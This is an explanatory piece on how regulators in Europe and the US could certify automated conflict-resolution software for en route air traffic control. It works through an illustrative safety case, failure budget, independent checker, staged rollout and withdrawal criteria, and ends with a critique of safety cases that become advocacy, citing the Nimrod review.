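In the European Union, Regulation 2017/373 requires the air traffic provider to argue that a change is safe and will stay safe. The national authority then decides whether to review the argument. In the United States, one part of the FAA oversees another.

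### Why learned systems fit these rules badly

Tracing works for a program like Hawk because a person wrote each rule for a reason, but in a neural network no single number implements "keep aircraft 5 miles apart". Coverage tests are also not useful for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

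The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to document how they collected and labelled the data and which training run produced the final model, as part of an approach it calls learning assurance. They would also test the model on separate data and estimate how well its performance will carry over to new situations. These steps can reveal a gap in the data or a mislabelled set of recordings, but they don't explain why the model chose a particular heading for an aircraft.

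Trust in such a system also depends on a precise description of the conditions in which it will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers limited guidance on turning such a description into requirements for the model and its data. For example, developers who specify "en route traffic in ordinary weather" have to decide how many recordings of slow climbs in strong winds are enough.

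SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are drafting a joint standard for learned systems, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It would judge a learned component by whether its performance reaches a set threshold. A program required to predict rates of descent to within 500 feet a minute in 99 per cent of cases could pass while getting the same heavily loaded evening flight wrong every day. Engineers therefore need to know which cases make up the other 1 per cent.

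### Where the new rules stand

EASA sorts AI into four levels according to what is left for people to do. EASA (2026) describes the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The air traffic examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old radar recordings |
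| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Suggesting a heading |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sending clearances while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention in real time | Separating a sector's traffic alone |

Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework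 to each part of aviation. The air traffic regulations EASA intends to amend include 2017/373 and the rules on controllers' licences. At the end of May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no second AI proposal, and EASA's September summary of its AI work didn't mention one.

Level 3 is further behind. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which explores systems whose human user is remote or absent, and also covers reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August. Even the final version would be guidance for early applicants, not a set of rules for approving an automated controller.

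The FAA has started from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, tells applicants to use existing safety methods wherever those still work and to start with low-risk functions. Initial approvals would cover only "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, and exclude "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA also wants AI decisions to be traceable to requirements, a property neural networks lack.

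An early project shows how cautious this approach is. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, who were free to ignore it. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for that one function. Their process was for aircraft equipment, so it doesn't settle how the FAA would approve AI in its own control centres.

The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover both aircraft and air traffic systems. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its planned publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only systems trained on labelled examples that stop learning before use, and only up to AL3, so developers can't use it if a hazard analysis calls for AL1 or AL2. A study of what reinforcement learning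 would need is due in mid-2027.

A learned system that sends clearances by itself therefore has no accepted route to approval. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI that EASA is considering, but the hazard belongs in the severity class that the new standard excludes. A program with hand-written rules, such as Hawk or Mallard, could in principle go through DO-278A today.

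### A safety case for resolving en route conflicts

Suppose a provider wants software to resolve conflicts in 50 en route sectors and send the clearances by data link without waiting for approval. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate how strong a claim each piece of evidence can support.

A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, and includes the assumptions. Keane and colleagues use this structure to assess Project Bluebird's simulator, but they leave out safety because the simulator doesn't direct real aircraft.

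The provider could claim that, in the stated conditions, the software will cause no more than one collision per billion flight hours and fewer serious losses of separation than rested controllers using today's tools. That collision rate is about a fifteenth of EUROCONTROL's ceiling, which leaves room for accidents caused by radar, radio, procedures and people.

The operating conditions could be:

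- The aircraft are between flight levels 290 and 410.
- The sector contains no more than 15 aircraft, which is as many as one controller can handle alone.
- Every aircraft has data link, and its radar position agrees with the position it broadcasts.
- No pilot has declared an emergency, and no storm is blocking a route.
- Every clearance leaves the aircraft in ensured separation for at least 15 minutes.

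These conditions remove some of the hardest cases, but only if the software detects when one no longer holds. A pilot will usually announce an emergency, and weather radar will show a storm, but an aircraft with a faulty altimeter may appear to meet every condition.

### The failure budget

A failure budget divides the acceptable risk among the ways a collision could happen. With an average of ten aircraft in a sector, one collision per billion flight hours equals 10⁻⁸ collisions per sector hour. The planner is the program that chooses clearances, and the checker is a separate program that can reject them.

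| How it starts | Rate per sector hour | Chance that the next defence fails | Chance of a collision after that | Collisions per sector hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses a dangerous clearance | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ (the checker misses it) | 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wrong data makes a dangerous clearance look safe | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 (the checker uses the same data) | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The software stops | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² (controllers take over too late) | 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
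| Causes that nobody has listed | | | | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

A collision is ten times as likely after wrong data because a false altitude can also mislead the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment. More than half the budget is a reserve because the engineers' list is bound to be incomplete.

The budget shows which figures matter most, but not whether the software meets them. For example, if the planner and checker share a fault and the checker misses one dangerous clearance in ten instead of one in 1,000, the first row alone rises to 10⁻⁷, ten times the whole budget.

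Daniels and Tudor would object to giving software a failure rate at all. A program that mishandles a situation will mishandle it every time, so its failures aren't random like those of a worn part. Supporters of failure rates reply that nobody knows when the situation will arise, so its timing can be treated as chance. This reasoning works for traffic and weather, which vary from hour to hour, but works badly for faults that depend on a date or a counter. Those faults can appear in every sector at once, so the provider has to look for them in other ways.

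### Simulation evidence

Simulation can test the planner's row of the budget, which allows one dangerous clearance in 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 simulated hours without a dangerous clearance would support that figure. Fifty sectors simulated in parallel would accumulate those hours in two and a half days.

Testing the checker takes much longer. To support the claim that it misses no more than one dangerous clearance in 1,000, it must reject about 3,000 of them without a miss. Engineers could write these by hand, but the checker might catch obvious handwritten mistakes and miss the planner's subtler ones. If the planner makes one such mistake every 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 takes 3 million simulated hours. At 60 clearances an hour and 10 seconds to simulate each, a thousand computers would need about three weeks.

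Some of the runs also have to be long. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535, so it works until the 65,536th use and then fails. At 60 clearances an hour, it would fail after about six and a half weeks. Testing 50 sectors for 60 hours each would not reveal the fault, but if all 50 went live on the same morning, they could all fail on the same day.

Simulation can't reveal a danger that the simulator doesn't include, and the trainee examination used to test Hawk left out spoken communication. The case for trusting such a system therefore also needs evidence from real traffic.

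### Shadow operation

During shadow operation, engineers record each clearance the software would have sent, simulate what would have followed and compare it with what the controller did. Instructors then study the cases where the two differ. Shadow operation also exposes the software to missing radar returns, late flight plans, real winds and pilots who don't do what they were told. When the software meets something the simulator lacks, engineers can add it to the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

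The planner and checker together are allowed to let through one dangerous clearance per million sector hours. A year of shadow operation in fifty sectors provides 438,000 hours, which isn't enough to confirm that they meet this budget. Even if no dangerous clearance got through that year, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would be about seven per million hours. Another six years without one would bring the bound down to the budget if the software didn't change in that time, which is unrealistic.

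In shadow operation, as in Project Bluebird's planned trial, the real aircraft would follow the human controller's instructions, so engineers could still only simulate the results of the software's own decisions. Shadow operation may also miss failures that occur only on rare dates. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

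### A checker that can reject a clearance

Testing can't establish the whole claim, so the checker has to support the rest. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the general idea of having a simple, verified program guard against the mistakes of the complicated program that does the work.

The checker in this example has one rule, which is to reject any clearance that does not ensure the aircraft stays separated from all the others for the next 15 minutes. It uses ranges instead of best guesses. For example, it allows for a pilot responding immediately or after a minute, and for an aircraft descending at anything from 500 to 4,000 feet a minute. Each clearance changes only one aircraft's path, so in a sector of 15 aircraft the checker needs to examine only 14 pairs.

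In the crossing example, suppose the planner proposes slowing the northbound airliner by 18 knots, so that the two aircraft would pass 5 miles apart. If the checker requires 8 miles of separation that far ahead, as ARGOS does, it rejects the clearance. The planner then proposes a descent to flight level 330. Even with the slowest response and descent, the northbound aircraft will be 1,000 feet below the other after three minutes, and the two won't come within 8 miles of each other until more than nine minutes have passed. The checker accepts the descent if the other 13 aircraft are clear of it.

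The rule is simple enough that engineers can try to prove mathematically that the program applies it correctly to every input within the stated ranges. In *DAIDALUS* (2015), César Muñoz and colleagues at NASA similarly used a theorem prover to verify the core algorithms that warn of traffic near a drone.

A proof does not show that the ranges are right or the data is accurate. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure may descend at 6,000 feet a minute, outside the checker's range. The checker should also have its own trajectory predictor, but it would still depend on the same radar and transponders as the planner.

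Rejecting a clearance also leaves the conflict unresolved, and the aircraft keep converging while the planner looks for another clearance. The provider could require the software to pass a conflict to a controller if it has no accepted clearance eight minutes before separation would be lost. If one conflict in 1,000 were passed on, and each sector had two conflicts an hour, controllers in the 50 sectors would together receive about one every ten hours.

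The checker could meet AL1, but it is less clear whether having a checker would let a learned planner meet a lower level. EASA accepts that AI tools used within aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but this principle does not cover software that sends clearances. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Unless regulators make an exception because of the checker, the provider would have to use a planner with hand-written rules.

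### Staged release

The provider should let the software act on live traffic only after all this, and on a small scale at first:

| Stage | Who sends clearances | Where | Least time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A controller, who sees the software's suggestion | Five sectors | Three months |
| 2 | The software, while a controller follows the traffic | One sector at night | Three months |
| 3 | The software | Five sectors, day and night | Six months |
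| 4 | The software | Fifty sectors, adding one control centre at a time | Until withdrawn or replaced |

Stage 3 provides about 21,900 sector hours. If no serious loss of separation occurs in that time, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that the software is at least as good as European controllers are now. One loss would extend the stage to nearly nine months.

Starting small also limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. Suppose the software causes one collision in a million sector hours, 100 times the budget. The chance of a collision during the six months of stage 3 would be about 2 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent if the provider had started with all 50 sectors.

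None of the stages can confirm a collision rate of 10⁻⁸ per sector hour. Six months may also miss the winter storms or the summer peak, so the provider should time stage 3 to cover the season that caused the most trouble in shadow operation.

### Fallback staffing

The same fault could stop the software in all 50 sectors at once, as one flight plan stopped both NATS computers in 20 seconds. A few spare controllers would be enough only if sectors lost the software one at a time. The provider therefore needs a qualified controller for every sector, at least until it has a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults, so it would save very little on staff in the early years.

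EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The provider has to show that controllers can take over within the 15 minutes of ensured separation. It could run unannounced simulator drills in which the software stops and a controller has to regain a full picture of the traffic. The budget is based on controllers failing to take over once in 100 attempts, so the provider would need about 300 successful drills in a row, or six per sector.

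Drills show how people perform when they half expect a drill. They are weaker evidence of how controllers would perform after a year without separating traffic by hand, so the provider would have to repeat the drills and keep giving controllers real traffic to handle. At least one drill should also cover all 50 sectors failing at once, because phone lines and supervisors that can cope with one failure may be overwhelmed by 50.

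### When to switch it off

The provider should decide before the launch what would make it withdraw the software. Some events should lead to immediate withdrawal, such as a dangerous clearance that the checker accepted, since the proof and the tests both said that this would almost never happen. Others need a count. The three listed rows of the budget allow one loss of separation in about 450,000 sector hours, or roughly one a year across 50 sectors. Suppose the rule is to suspend the software after three in a calendar year:

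- Software that meets the budget has a 7 per cent chance of a needless suspension in any year.
- Software ten times worse reaches three losses after just under four months on average.
- Software as bad as today's average for controllers reaches three after about 16 days.

Rejected clearances can give an earlier warning. If the planner meets its target, the checker will catch about 1.2 dangerous clearances a day across the 50 sectors. Six or more in one day would happen by chance only about once every two years, so that many would be good reason to return the sectors to controllers while engineers look for the cause.

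These rules are much better at detecting a general decline than a rare fault. They would have given no warning before a flight plan stopped NATS's computers, because the program was working normally until the plan arrived. Withdrawing the software also carries risks, so it should hand back one sector at a time unless the danger is immediate.

### Reports, investigations and updates

EU rules give aviation staff 72 hours to report a serious occurrence. Software won't detect when it has made a mistake that should be reported, so the provider has to record every input, proposed clearance, rejection and version number automatically. Controllers and pilots should still be able to report clearances that were legal but strange. Every provider that uses the same software should receive the reports, because their systems share the same faults. The provider should also publish how many hours the system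 has operated, so that others can calculate the rate of incidents.

After an accident, investigators need to run the exact version involved on the recorded data, with access to its code and, for a learned system, its training data. The supplier may want to keep these secret, so the provider should make sure the contract gives investigators access. Investigators also need to be independent of everyone who approved the system. This is especially important in the United States, where the FAA would be both the operator and the regulator. The NTSB is independent of the FAA but can only make recommendations, and the FAA's response to its 2016 request for controller training shows that a recommendation may achieve little.

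An update requires redoing part of the safety case. Daniels and Tudor would have engineers collect new test evidence after any change unless they can justify keeping the old evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires developers to analyze the effects of even moving a trained model to different hardware.

A separate checker greatly reduces the work needed to update the system. If engineers change only the planner, the proof of the checker remains valid. They can repeat the planner's 3,000 hours of testing in two and a half days, but they also need a new set of 3,000 dangerous clearances, because the new planner may make mistakes that the checker is worse at catching. The new version should then go through shadow operation and the small stages again. If a fault is urgent, the provider should return to the previous version or to controllers instead of rushing out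 a correction.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The organisation that writes a safety case usually wants approval. Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the danger. Its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports.

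Leveson's remedy is to have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting while engineers can still change the design. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, turns a similar idea into a method. Its users list the reasons to doubt each claim and then try to remove them with evidence. For the claim that the checker rejects dangerous clearances, the doubts would include that the altitudes it receives may be false, that aircraft may descend faster than it allows for, and that the test cases may not resemble the planner's real mistakes. Engineers can remove the doubt about test cases with more simulation, but some doubt about altitudes will remain, and the regulator should see it.

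Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, written by the people who operate the system, and renamed "risk cases". Renaming them won't change much, but shortening them would make unresolved hazards harder to hide.

Some researchers propose calculating a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed in 2017 that these methods can give implausible results, such as high confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence. A list of unresolved doubts is more useful to a regulator than such a figure.

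An outside team is probably the most important remedy, although there is little evidence about how well any of the remedies works. The Nimrod's adviser was independent only on paper, so the team also needs time, access to the software and a reason to find faults. The regulator could choose the team, have the provider pay for it and publish its findings alongside the provider's case. Before launch, the provider should also publish its rules for withdrawing the software, because the pressure to relax them will be greatest once airlines depend on it.
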